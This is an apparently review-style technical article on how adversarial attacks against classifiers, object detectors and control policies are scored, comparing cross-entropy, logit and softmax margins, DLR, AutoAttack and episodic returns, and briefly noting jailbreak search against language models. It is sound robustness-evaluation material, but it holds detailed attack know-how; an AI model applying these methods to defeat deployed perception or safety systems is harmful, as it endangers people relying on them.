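# Score functions for adversarial attacks on agents: loss margins, confidence drops and episodic returns

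## What a score function does when an agent is attacked

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a trained model's input or surroundings that makes the model do its task badly. The word "agent" here covers any such model, whether it is a classifier that labels a photograph once or a policy that steers a car through a town for several minutes. A score function is the rule that turns the agent's behaviour under attack into a number. Attackers use this number to look for better attacks, and evaluators use it to state how much damage an attack did.

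NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term "evasion attack" for an attack that changes only the inputs to a trained model. Poisoning attacks, by contrast, corrupt a model during training. NIST finds early instances of evasion attacks in a 1988 paper and in 2004 work on spam filters. In 2013 two research groups independently found the method that made the field grow. They wrote the attacker's goal as an objective and followed its gradient to find adversarial examples, inputs that stay close to the original but change a neural network's answer. Later attacks altered physical objects instead of image files. Stickers on a road sign can defeat a sign classifier, and a printed pair of eyeglass frames can defeat face recognition.

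### Budgets, outputs and returns

Attacks come with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Without one, an attacker could change the label by swapping a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, which would show no weakness in the model. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the textbook case, in which each pixel may change by at most 8/255 of the full range, or 8 steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines the budget more generally, as a set of allowed perturbations around each input. For an attacker who alters a simulated street, the budget is a permitted range for each feature of the scene, such as camera height or the angle of the light.

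What the score can read depends on what the agent puts out. A classifier produces one raw number per class, its logits, and the softmax function converts these into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$ and $p_j$ is its softmax value. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "stop sign", "speed limit" and "billboard" become softmax values of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The margin is the true class's output minus the highest other output. If the picture shows a stop sign, the margin is 2 on the logits and 0.73 on the softmax values. An attack that pushes the margin below zero has changed the predicted label.

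An object detector outputs boxes, each with four coordinates and a confidence for every class. One box might be summarized as "truck, left of the frame, 0.92". A single image can yield many boxes, several of them on the same truck, so the definition of a score for detectors has to specify which box it uses.

At each step, a policy receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a reward, until the run, or episode, ends. The sum of the rewards is the episodic return. *CIVA* (2026) studies attacks on agents that act from camera images. Its unattacked agent makes a simulated figure walk and collects a return of 952.25 over an episode of 1,000 steps, or about 0.95 a step.

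### The attack loop

*SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2020), short for semantic adversarial diagnostic attacks, fits classifiers, detectors and policies into one scheme. "Semantic" means that the attacker alters things that have a meaning, such as viewpoint, weather or the layout of a road, although the scheme also covers noise on individual pixels. "Diagnostic" means that the aim is to map the whole range of conditions under which an agent fails.

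1. The adversary, itself a trained model, proposes a vector of environment parameters μ from within the permitted range.
2. The environment $E_\mu$ starts in a first state and produces an observation $o_t$. The agent $A$ responds with an action $a_t$.
3. The environment returns a reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$, which depends on its current state and the action, and moves to the next state. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the episode ends at step $T$.
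4. The rewards add up to the episode score, $Q(A, E_\mu) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$.
5. The adversary receives $Q$, adjusts itself to produce lower values, and proposes the next μ.

An attack succeeds when $Q \le \tau$, where τ is a success threshold that the evaluator picks for the task. (The paper writes the threshold as ε, but most attack papers reserve that letter for the perturbation budget.) After training, the adversary draws a fresh batch of parameters. Hamdi and colleagues report the share of the batch with $Q \le \tau$ as the attack fooling rate, which most other authors would call the attack success rate (ASR).

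The adversary uses only μ and $Q$, so it doesn't need access to the internals of the agent or the simulator, but it does need many runs. In their own version, Hamdi and colleagues first test the agent under many random settings, keep the 100 with the lowest $Q$, and train a generative network to produce more settings like those. For the detector, they rendered 20,000 images per object class. For driving, where each data point takes a 15-minute episode, they used only 1,000 settings, which is still 250 hours of simulation if the episodes run one after another.

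The selection step uses only the order of the scores, so a score function for this kind of adversary has to rank bad outcomes correctly, but the size of the differences between scores hardly matters.

### Three definitions of Q

For a classifier there is only one step, so $T = 1$ and the score is a softmax margin, cut off at zero:

$$Q_{\text{classifier}} = \max\left(p_y - \max_{j \ne y} p_j,\; 0\right)$$

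where $y$ is the true class. The threshold is zero, and a tie counts as a success for the attacker. Because of the cut-off, the score cannot tell a narrow misclassification from a wide one. Suppose one attack leaves the stop sign at 0.49 against 0.51 for the speed limit, and another leaves it at 0.01 against 0.98. The plain margins are −0.02 and −0.97, but $Q$ is 0 for both. If the only question is whether the label changed, nothing is lost. An attacker who wants the effect to survive a change of camera would probably like to know the difference, though, and so would any search that keeps the lowest-scoring candidates, since every success now ties with every other. Hamdi and colleagues never had to deal with this in practice: they ran experiments on detection, driving and drone racing, and wrote down the classifier formula to show that the older pixel attacks are a special case of their loop.

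Other attacks keep the negative part of the margin. Those that *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) aims to block minimise an unclipped margin and stop once it falls below zero or the query budget runs out. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) uses a margin loss with an extra parameter, κ, that controls how far past the boundary the search should go.

For a detector, Hamdi and colleagues take the $J$ most confident boxes $b$ in the image and read off the highest confidence in the true class that any of them still carries:

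$$Q_{\text{detector}} = \max_{b \,\in\, \text{top } J} p_y(b)$$

Remaining confidence is the detector's confidence under attack, while a confidence drop is the confidence without the attack minus the confidence with it. The two can rank attacks differently. Suppose an attack lowers the detector's confidence in a badly lit truck from 0.35 to 0.28, and another lowers its confidence in a well-lit truck from 0.95 to 0.40. The first attack is stronger by remaining confidence, although it lowered the confidence by only 0.07, compared with 0.55 for the second. At the detection threshold of 0.3 that Hamdi and colleagues use, only the first attack counts as a success.

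A practical reason to score confidence itself rather than a drop in confidence is that a drop requires a baseline. When an attacker adds noise to a photograph, the original serves as the baseline, but a scene that the adversary composes from scratch has no original, so someone would first have to pick a reference view. The formula also does not check where the box is. This matters little with one object in each scene, but in a crowded street a confident "truck" box on the wrong vehicle would keep $Q$ high.

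For the driving agent, the reward is 1 if the car safely reaches its target and 0 otherwise, and the score is the average over five runs with different start and end points:

$$Q_{\text{driving}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}[\text{run } i \text{ reaches its target safely}]$$

Strictly speaking, this departs from the loop, in which $Q$ belongs to a single episode. A single episode would give only 0 or 1, while averaging five gives six possible values but takes five times as many episodes. The scale is still coarse, and it omits a distinction that matters for safety, because a car that stops at the kerb until time runs out scores the same 0 as a car that hits a pedestrian. The drone-racing score in the same paper, the percentage of gates the drone passes, gives a graded number from one flight.

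### Search score, reported measure and harm

In the loop, $Q$ guides the adversary's search and, after the comparison with τ, also produces the published fooling rate. Both uses rest on the assumption that a low $Q$ goes with harm. The search score, the reported measure and the harm are separate, and much of the trouble in reading attack results comes from merging them. The search score is the number the attacker optimises while looking for an attack. The reported measure is the number the evaluator publishes as the attack's effect. The harm is the event people want to prevent, such as a collision.

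Engineers who test aircraft and cars in simulation have kept the harm, the search score and the reported result separate for longer. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes nearly the same loop, in which an adversary disturbs the environment of a system whose internals it cannot see. A safety property defines the harm, for example by requiring that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment. A cost function guides the search, and is often the miss distance, the closest the two aircraft come to each other. When the task is to estimate risk, the reported result is the probability of failure under a model of how likely each disturbance is. Miss distances of 600 and 3,000 feet both satisfy the safety property, and neither counts as a failure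 in the probability, but the search uses the difference between them to move toward an accident.

A search score needs to indicate which way to change the input, and the attacker must be able to compute it with the resources available. If the attacker has access to the model's internals, the direction comes from a gradient. Mądry and colleagues repeatedly move each pixel a small step in whichever direction raises the model's loss, then bring the image back within the perturbation budget if it has gone outside. This method can't use a score that is flat almost everywhere, such as a record of whether the label changed, because the score gives it no direction to follow.

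Without a gradient, the attacker must query the model many times. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) alter square patches at random positions and use the model's output scores to guide the search. This takes little compute for image classifiers, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. For the driving agent of Hamdi and colleagues, 1,000 queries take the 250 hours of simulation already mentioned. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) therefore judge a search method by the total length of simulation it uses before finding a failure.

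Even a search score that meets these demands can lead an attack away from success. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with a two-dimensional input and a budget of 0.8. Maximising the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss for classifiers, uses the whole budget on one coordinate and leaves the classifier's answer correct, so an evaluator who tried only the loss would call the input safe. An attack of the same size that maximises a margin changes both coordinates and produces a wrong answer.

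The reported measure needs a fixed meaning. Attackers may change their search score halfway through if the new one works better, but an evaluator who changes the reported measure halfway through ends up with two numbers that can't be compared. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability is defined only once someone has fixed what counts as success, which attempts are included and under what conditions they take place. They give the analogy of a medical trial, where no one would accept a comparison of three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, however many patients took part. Attack papers make similarly mismatched comparisons fairly often. For control agents, *RoAd-RL* (2026) describes evaluation as fragmented by custom implementations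 and inconsistent protocols, and offers a common software library as a remedy.

Some attacks use no search score. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that the model had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything. The number of pages that evade the detector is still a good measure to report.

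A score can have a fixed meaning and still be irrelevant to the harm it is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of counting a language model's response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply that rule consistently, but the results would have no bearing on safety. Relevance is harder to judge in real cases. A lower softmax value for "stop sign" matters if the car then fails to stop, which depends on the rest of its system. With language models, there are more steps between the score and the harm. Rando and colleagues describe attackers who search for inputs that make a model begin its answer with a phrase of agreement, and evaluators who then use a second model to judge whether the answer was harmful. The opening phrase, the second model's verdict and the answer's actual usefulness to a criminal are three different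 things. Misclassifying an image within a pixel budget is easier to define, but they consider even that "toy" problem largely unsolved.

### Which way is stronger, and what "score-based" means

In the loop of Hamdi and colleagues a low $Q$ means a strong attack, because $Q$ is the agent's score and the adversary wants the agent to do badly. Attack losses usually run the other way. Mądry and colleagues define the attacker's problem as finding the allowed perturbation δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

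$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where $S$ is the budget, θ the model's parameters, $x$ the input and $y$ its true class. With cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, so the stop sign at softmax value 0.844 has a loss of 0.17, and an attack that brings it down to 0.1 raises the loss to 2.30. The agent's confidence falls while the attacker's loss climbs.

Descriptions of the same method can differ on whether it raises or lowers the loss. NIST writes that projected gradient descent, the step-and-pull-back attack of Mądry and colleagues, "minimizes the loss function", but Mądry and colleagues present it as descent on the *negative* loss, which is ascent on the loss. Minimising does make sense for an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, who can lower the loss for that answer. Margin losses add to the confusion because researchers call them losses but minimise them.

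*CIVA* uses arrows in its results table to show whether the attacker wants each score to go down or up. Episode reward should go down. The percentage drop in reward should go up, and so should the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the agent's action probabilities are with and without the attack. Two more columns also have arrows, but they measure how conspicuous the perturbation is, so a good value there doesn't indicate damage. Corso and colleagues also use robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies its safety property. A negative value shows by how much the run violated the property.

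| Quantity | Source | A stronger attack makes it | Point of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode score $Q$ | Hamdi and colleagues | lower | at or below τ |
| Unclipped margin | *Dashed Line Defense* | lower | below 0 |
| Robustness of a run | Corso and colleagues | lower | below 0 |
| Cross-entropy loss on the true class | Mądry and colleagues | higher | no fixed value |
| Episode reward | *CIVA* | lower | evaluator must set one |
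| Drop in reward, per cent | *CIVA* | higher | evaluator must set one |

The term "score-based attack" refers to what the attacker can access, not to the use of a score to evaluate the attack. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of attacks on models whose internals the attacker cannot inspect, uses the term for attacks that need the classifier's full vector of outputs, either probabilities or logits. NIST uses it the same way. In decision-based attacks, by contrast, the attacker gets only the final label, and in transfer attacks, the attacker develops the attack on a substitute model and then tries it on the real one.

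So the label "score-based" doesn't determine which score guides the search or which measure is reported. An evaluator can publish a success rate for a score-based attack, or compute margins for a decision-based one if they have access to outputs the attacker lacked. The loop of Hamdi and colleagues is score-based in the usual sense against the detector, where $Q$ is one of the model's own confidences, but not against the driving agent, where the adversary learns only how many of five trips ended well and sees none of the network's outputs.

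## Scoring attacks on classifiers: margins and losses

A classifier produces one output per input, so an attack on it has to be scored from a single list of logits. Most published attacks use one of four formulas as their search score: cross-entropy, the logit margin, the softmax margin or the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). Evaluators usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack. A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The reported figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, since a better search may fool the model on images where the first search failed.

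### Four formulas and what they push on

Let $y$ be the true class and $r$ the strongest rival, meaning the wrong class with the highest logit. Then:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

$$\text{logit margin} = z_y - z_r \qquad\qquad \text{softmax margin} = p_y - p_r$$

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - z_r}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

In the last formula, $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits, so DLR needs at least three classes. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced DLR. An attacker tries to raise it, and a value above zero means the label has changed. Many papers reverse the sign of the margin so that the attacker can maximise it like a loss, which makes the sign worth checking before reading a results table.

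Suppose a classifier outputs logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is the true one. The softmax values are then 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The last column below gives the weight that an attacker's gradient step puts on each logit. A negative weight means the step is meant to lower that logit.

| Score | Stronger attack makes it | At logits (2, 1, 0) | At logits (20, 10, 0) | Weights at (2, 1, 0) |
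|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | higher | 0.41 | 0.00005 | −0.33, +0.24, +0.09 |
| Logit margin | lower | 1 | 10 | −1, +1, 0 |
| Softmax margin | lower | 0.42 | 0.9999 | −0.39, +0.35, +0.04 |
| DLR | higher | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25, +0.50, −0.25 |

Cross-entropy gives the true class a weight of $p_y - 1$ and each wrong class $i$ a weight of $p_i$, so the attacker pushes up every wrong class in proportion to its probability. The logit margin moves only the true class and the current rival, with weights that don't depend on the model's confidence. DLR also raises the rival, but it lowers the third class along with the true one. Croce and Hein chose its denominator to steer the search toward inputs where the top two logits are nearly equal and the third is well below them, which is where the decision is about to flip.

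The softmax margin is a blend. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, showed that its gradient, with the sign reversed for an attacker who maximises, splits into two familiar pieces:

$$\nabla (p_r - p_y) = p_y \,\nabla(-\log p_y) + p_r \,\nabla \log p_r$$

The $p_y$ term is the ordinary cross-entropy attack, which drives the true class down, and the $p_r$ term is a targeted attack that drives the rival up. If $m$ is the softmax margin, the weights on the logits are $-p_y(1-m)$ for the true class, $p_r(1+m)$ for the rival and $m\,p_i$ for any other class. The weight on the other classes disappears as $m$ approaches zero, so the attack concentrates on the rival as it nears success.

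### Why raw margins do not carry over between models

Multiplying all of a model's logits by 10 changes none of its decisions, so it makes the same mistakes under the same perturbations. But its margins change. For example, the logit margin can go from 1 to 10 and the softmax margin from 0.42 to 0.9999. So if model A keeps an average logit margin of 10 under attack and model B an average of 1, that is no reason to think A is more robust. Raw margins can be used to compare attacks on one model, but not to compare different models.

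DLR doesn't change under this rescaling or when a constant is added to every logit. It still doesn't provide a common scale, because it also depends on the third-largest logit. Logits of 2, 1 and −8 have the same logit margin as 2, 1 and 0, but their DLR is −0.1 rather than −0.5, which looks much closer to a successful attack.

Rescaling the logits can also disrupt the attacker's search. At logits of 20, 10 and 0, the cross-entropy weights shrink to about 0.00005. Small weights alone do little harm to the most common attacks under a per-pixel budget, which use only the sign of the gradient. But at logits of 200, 100 and 0, the rival's probability is about $10^{-44}$, below the normal range of single-precision arithmetic. The weights can then round to exactly zero, leaving the attacker no gradient to follow.

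### A higher loss on a correct answer

Cross-entropy can mislead an attacker even without numerical error. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) give a construction that shows this in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. In a ten-class example, one perturbation leaves the true class with probability 0.11, one rival with 0.09 and the other eight with 0.10 each, so the answer is still correct and the loss is 2.21. Another perturbation leaves the true class at 0.49 and one rival at 0.51, so the answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the failed perturbation over the successful one. The softmax margins, 0.01 and −0.02, rank the two correctly.

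*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) derives the range of cross-entropy values in which the loss doesn't show whether an attack changed the label. A wrong answer always has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, or 0.69, but a correct answer can have any value up to log $K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. The range therefore widens as classes are added, with an upper limit of 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. With only two classes the range disappears, and cross-entropy ranks attacks on a given image exactly as the logit margin does.

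Cross-entropy nevertheless works well for training, and Robey and colleagues explain why it can still fail as an attacker's objective. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Reducing cross-entropy during training therefore limits the error, but an attacker can increase it without causing a misclassification.

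Robey and colleagues prove that the logit margin is the right target for an attacker. The attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget, and the rival class, for which the rival's logit exceeds the true class's by the most. If this largest excess is positive, the perturbation is an adversarial example; otherwise none exists. The guarantee holds only for the true maximum, and gradient steps on a neural network may stop short of it. Their attack, BETA, makes one run per rival class and keeps the best result. With 30 steps per run, it came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that takes much more computation, on nine leading robust models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An older targeted attack by Croce and Hein, also with 30 steps, did as well as BETA or very slightly better on all nine. The experiment supports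 attacking each rival in turn with a difference of logits, but it gives no reason to choose BETA over the older attack. One run per rival would also take a lot of computation on a problem with a thousand classes.

### Experiments that favoured logits

The preference for logits goes back to Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a chosen target class. Their method minimised the size of the change plus a constant $c$ times an objective $f$, and they compared seven candidates for $f$. The candidates included cross-entropy, a softmax margin and a logit margin, with both margins clipped at zero like the classifier score of Hamdi and colleagues. They tested 1,000 random instances with three methods of keeping pixels within the valid range. For each instance they tried 20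 values of $c$ by binary search, with 10,000 optimisation steps per value. The ranges below cover the three pixel methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The size of the change is its Euclidean length.

| Objective | Success, easiest target | Success, average target | Success, hardest target | Mean change, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.37–9.48 |
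| Softmax margin | 80–83% | 44–74% | 18–53% | 2.93–18.90 |
| Logit margin | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.89–7.50 |

Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, but their results only partly support this. Cross-entropy always found an adversarial example, though it needed larger changes than the logit margin, while the softmax margin failed on many instances. The means in the last column can mislead because they cover only successful attacks. The softmax margin's 2.93 looks like the best figure in the column, but it comes from the pixel method, with which the softmax margin succeeded on only 18% of instances, presumably the easy ones.

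Their explanation is that a single constant $c$ has to keep the size term and the objective in proportion for the whole search. Between the original image and the adversarial example, the target's logit changes roughly in a straight line, while its softmax value follows an S-curve that is nearly flat at both ends, where the objective hardly responds to the input. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) recommends logit objectives for a similar reason. With a logit objective, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on every image for two small CIFAR-10 models, whereas objectives built on softmax values or cross-entropy can stall.

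The choice had already affected the evaluation of a published defence. Defensive distillation divides the logits by a constant during training and drops the division afterwards, which leaves a network with very large logits. Its inventors tested it with an attack that normally uses the logits, but they switched the attack to the softmax outputs. Carlini and Wagner confirmed the switch with the inventors, attacked distilled networks with their own methods, and concluded that the defence had only limited value.

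Croce and Hein isolated the effect of logit scale. They ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) with cross-entropy against a published CIFAR-10 model, using 1,000 test images and a budget of 0.031 per pixel, then repeated the attack with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and the attack achieved almost nothing. Dividing the logits gave a far lower, more accurate estimate of robustness, even though it doesn't change any of the model's predicted labels.

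On the full test set, the model's clean accuracy is 81.30%. Croce and Hein ran seven versions of the cross-entropy attack, with different step sizes, with and without momentum, and with their own automatic step-size method, Auto-PGD. All seven left accuracy at 78.94%. The same seven versions with the logit margin reduced it to between 40% and 42%. The identical cross-entropy results are a symptom of a zero gradient, which makes the step size irrelevant, but an evaluator who saw only those runs might take the agreement as confirmation that the model is robust. Another model in the study, with a clean accuracy of 93.52%, kept 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR.

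The effect was smaller for most models. Across 43 models with per-pixel budgets, Auto-PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the logit margin and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, the logit margin was worse than DLR by up to 21 points and never better by more than 5. The choice of loss made little difference for budgets on Euclidean distance.

### AutoAttack

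Croce and Hein drew the conclusion that no single search score is safe, and built AutoAttack to avoid depending on one. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, aimed at nine rival classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, also with nine targets
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries

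An image counts as broken if any of the four changes its label. This is sound because each success is an actual misclassification within the budget, whichever score guided the search, and anyone can check it by running the model.

AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models from published defences. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. No component of AutoAttack was the strongest attack on every model. The largest gap between a component and the best attack on the same model was 89 points for cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for targeted DLR.

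Two exceptions complicate the case for margins. The first is defences that add randomness, so the same image can get different labels on different runs. Cross-entropy was the best component against these, with DLR close behind. An attack that barely crosses the boundary may fail on the next run, and cross-entropy keeps lowering the true class's probability after the label has changed. The second exception is a model with deliberately discontinuous layers, which shows that a better loss is only a partial remedy when gradients are uninformative. Its robust accuracy was 39.99% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR, but 20.44% under Square Attack.

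### The return of the softmax margin

Despite these results, Xie and colleagues found that a softmax margin gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on all 29 models they tested. The models came from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, which ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Ten classify CIFAR-10 images, eight CIFAR-100 and eleven ImageNet, which contains photographs in a thousand classes. Every attack used 100 steps of PGD, and only the loss varied. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 for the CIFAR models and 4/255 for ImageNet. Robust accuracy under the softmax margin was 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points lower than under the best of the other three losses, and the difference averaged 1.22 points on ImageNet.

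The figures for one ImageNet model, Swin-L, with a clean accuracy of 78.18%, put the size of the effect in context.

| Attack on Swin-L | Robust accuracy (lower = stronger attack) |
|---|---|
| PGD, DLR | 59.80% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 59.47% |
| PGD, logit margin | 59.31% |
| PGD, softmax margin | 57.97% |
| PGD, loss designed to limit floating-point error | 57.58% |
| PGD, alternating losses | 57.50% |
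| Margin Decomposition (logit margin, two stages) | 57.42% |
| Probability Margin Attack (softmax margin, two stages) | 57.35% |
| AutoAttack | 57.26% |
| Probability Margin Attack plus targeted Auto-PGD | 57.20% |

The Probability Margin Attack changes both the loss and the search used in PGD. The first stage attacks one of the margin's two terms, either raising the rival class's probability or lowering the true class's, and switches between these on successive restarts. The second stage attacks the whole margin from the point the first stage reached. Xie and colleagues took this procedure from an earlier attack, Margin Decomposition, which does the same with logits. On Swin-L, the softmax margin beats the logit margin by 1.34 points in plain PGD but by only 0.07 points in the two-stage procedure, so a better search could also supply most of the gain from the better loss.

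The headline comparison also leaves out two strong competing attacks, PGD with alternating losses and PGD with the loss designed against floating-point error. Each beats plain PGD with the softmax margin on 28 of the 29 models. The practical gain is mostly speed. The Probability Margin Attack nearly matches AutoAttack in about 3% of the running time. Combined with targeted Auto-PGD, it beats AutoAttack on every model tested, in about a quarter of the time.

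### Why softmax failed in one study and won in another

The gradient formula explains both results. When the model is overconfident, $p_y$ is close to 1, but it multiplies a cross-entropy gradient that is close to zero. The rival's term is also small because its factor $p_r$ is close to zero. The softmax margin's gradient therefore shrinks on the same inputs as the cross-entropy gradient, and at about the same rate, so the softmax margin would have done no better on the model that Croce and Hein rescaled.

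The same formula helps when the model is unsure. Suppose the true class has probability 0.30, the rival 0.28, and hundreds of other classes share the remaining 0.42. Under cross-entropy, 40% of the upward push goes to the rival and the rest is spread over classes that have no chance of winning. Under the softmax margin, the rival gets 97%. Earlier in the attack, when the true class is well ahead, the softmax margin gives the other classes a larger share, so a different rival can emerge. The logit margin always puts the whole upward push on the rival that is currently leading. Xie and colleagues offer roughly this explanation, and it fits their finding that the softmax margin's lead was largest on ImageNet, the dataset with the most classes.

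In their main results, Xie and colleagues report accuracies rather than the distribution of true-class probabilities on each model, which would show whether the 29 models were in fact unsure. The accuracies still allow an indirect check. If softmax gradients had vanished, cross-entropy would have failed as it did on the rescaled model, where it lowered accuracy by barely 2 points. On Swin-L it lowered accuracy by almost 19 points, leaving it 2.2 points higher than AutoAttack did. The largest such gap on any of the 29 models was 9.2 points, on an ImageNet model that mixes several classifiers, but the softmax margin still did well there, leaving accuracy at 59.20% against AutoAttack's 58.31%. So the gradients evidently did not vanish on most images, although a gap of several points could easily include a few overconfident images.

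There is also a selection effect, because a defence whose apparent strength came from oversized logits would do badly under AutoAttack and not reach the top of RobustBench. The leaderboard had therefore already excluded the kind of model on which softmax scores fail. Relying on the softmax margin alone would be risky for a new defence that nobody has attacked properly.

### Ranking models by their loss

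Robey and colleagues study how to choose among perturbations of one image on one model. Le and colleagues instead ask whether ranking *models* by worst-case loss gives the same order as ranking them by worst-case error. They prove that the two rankings always agree only if the loss is the classification error itself, multiplied by a positive constant and perhaps shifted by a fixed amount for each label. No graded score meets that condition, including cross-entropy, the logit margin and DLR.

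A model can make more errors than another and still have a lower average loss if it is more confident when it is correct. For example, suppose two models classify the same 100 images. Model A gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on 99 images and 0.01 on the other, so it makes one error and has an average cross-entropy of 0.06. Model B gives the true class a probability of 0.60 on every image, so it makes no errors but has an average cross-entropy of 0.51. The same can happen with any loss that distinguishes a confident correct answer from a hesitant one.

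A second theorem shows that for each of these losses and any positive budget, there is a data set and a pair of models such that one model has no robust error, the other is wrong almost everywhere, and the wrong one is ranked better by the loss. This is an existence proof with freely constructed models, so it doesn't show how often this happens with trained networks, and there is little evidence on that question. Le and colleagues compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others on the ordinary test set. They highlight one of the eight that had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the first network at every setting they tried. Their more extreme reversals come from single images they selected for the purpose.

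All of this is compatible with classical theory on surrogate losses, the smooth losses used in place of classification error. The theory's central property is consistency, which means that driving the loss to its minimum also drives the error to its minimum. When two models are both some way from the minimum, the one with the lower loss can still have the higher error.

Together, the two sets of results show that the logit margin is a correct search score for one image on one model, provided the search finds the maximum, but that it is unsound as a reported measure for comparing models, as is every other graded loss. The attack that Le and colleagues propose follows this distinction. It uses gradients of logit differences to find nearby misclassified inputs, then uses classification error to decide how to divide the perturbation budget across images, so that some can change more than others.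 On one CIFAR-10 network with a limit on the mean squared change, their attack reduced accuracy to 25.19%, compared with 31.42% for the next-best search. Under the usual separate limit on each image, AutoAttack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 55.54%, compared with 58.54% for their attack.

### Choosing and reporting a score

An evaluator with access to gradients should search with several losses and count an image as broken if any of them breaks it. A sensible minimum is cross-entropy, a targeted logit difference or DLR loss, and one attack that needs no gradients. Extra searches can only bring the estimate closer to the true robust accuracy. Measuring what share of the gradient is exactly zero takes little compute, as does repeating one attack with the logits divided by 10 or 100. If the rescaled attack lowers the robust accuracy, the earlier result reflected the scale of the logits.

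The number to publish is the error rate, or equivalently the robust accuracy, at a stated budget and on a stated set of images. It means the same thing for every model, whichever loss the attack used to find the errors.

Margins show how close an attack came to changing the labels of the images that survived it. Two attacks may both leave a model at 57% accuracy, while one of them has brought many of the surviving images very close to the decision boundary. Sorting the survivors by the lowest margin the attack reached shows which ones are worth trying again with more steps, more restarts or a different target class. This works within one model, where the scale of the logits is fixed. To compare near misses between models, an evaluator can measure how far each image has to move before its label changes. Le and colleagues estimate that distance by repeatedly halving the gap between a correctly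 classified input and a misclassified one. The result is in units of the input, so rescaling the logits doesn't affect it, but the search may miss a shorter distance.

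## Scoring attacks on object detectors: confidence drops and missed objects

A detector can miss an object entirely, whereas a classifier always gives some answer about its image. Most attacks on detectors try to cause such misses, usually with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that someone wears, sticks on a car roof or lays on the ground nearby. Detectors process the network's raw output in several steps before reporting the final boxes, and the common scores use values from different stages of this process.

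### From candidate boxes to detections

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, describe the usual sequence:

1. The network proposes many candidate boxes. Each has coordinates, an objectness score for how likely it is to contain any object at all, and a score for every class.
2. The detector multiplies objectness by the class score to get the box's confidence, and discards boxes below a cut-off.
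3. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. Where two remaining boxes overlap by more than a set amount, only the more confident one stays. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

Suppose a detector proposes three boxes in a street scene with one pedestrian. The first fits her closely and has an objectness of 0.96 and a person score of 0.99, giving a confidence of 0.95. The second is slightly shifted and has a confidence of 0.88. The third is on a litter bin and has a confidence of 0.20. A cut-off of 0.3 removes the third box, and non-maximum suppression removes the second as a duplicate, so the detector outputs one person with a confidence of 0.95.

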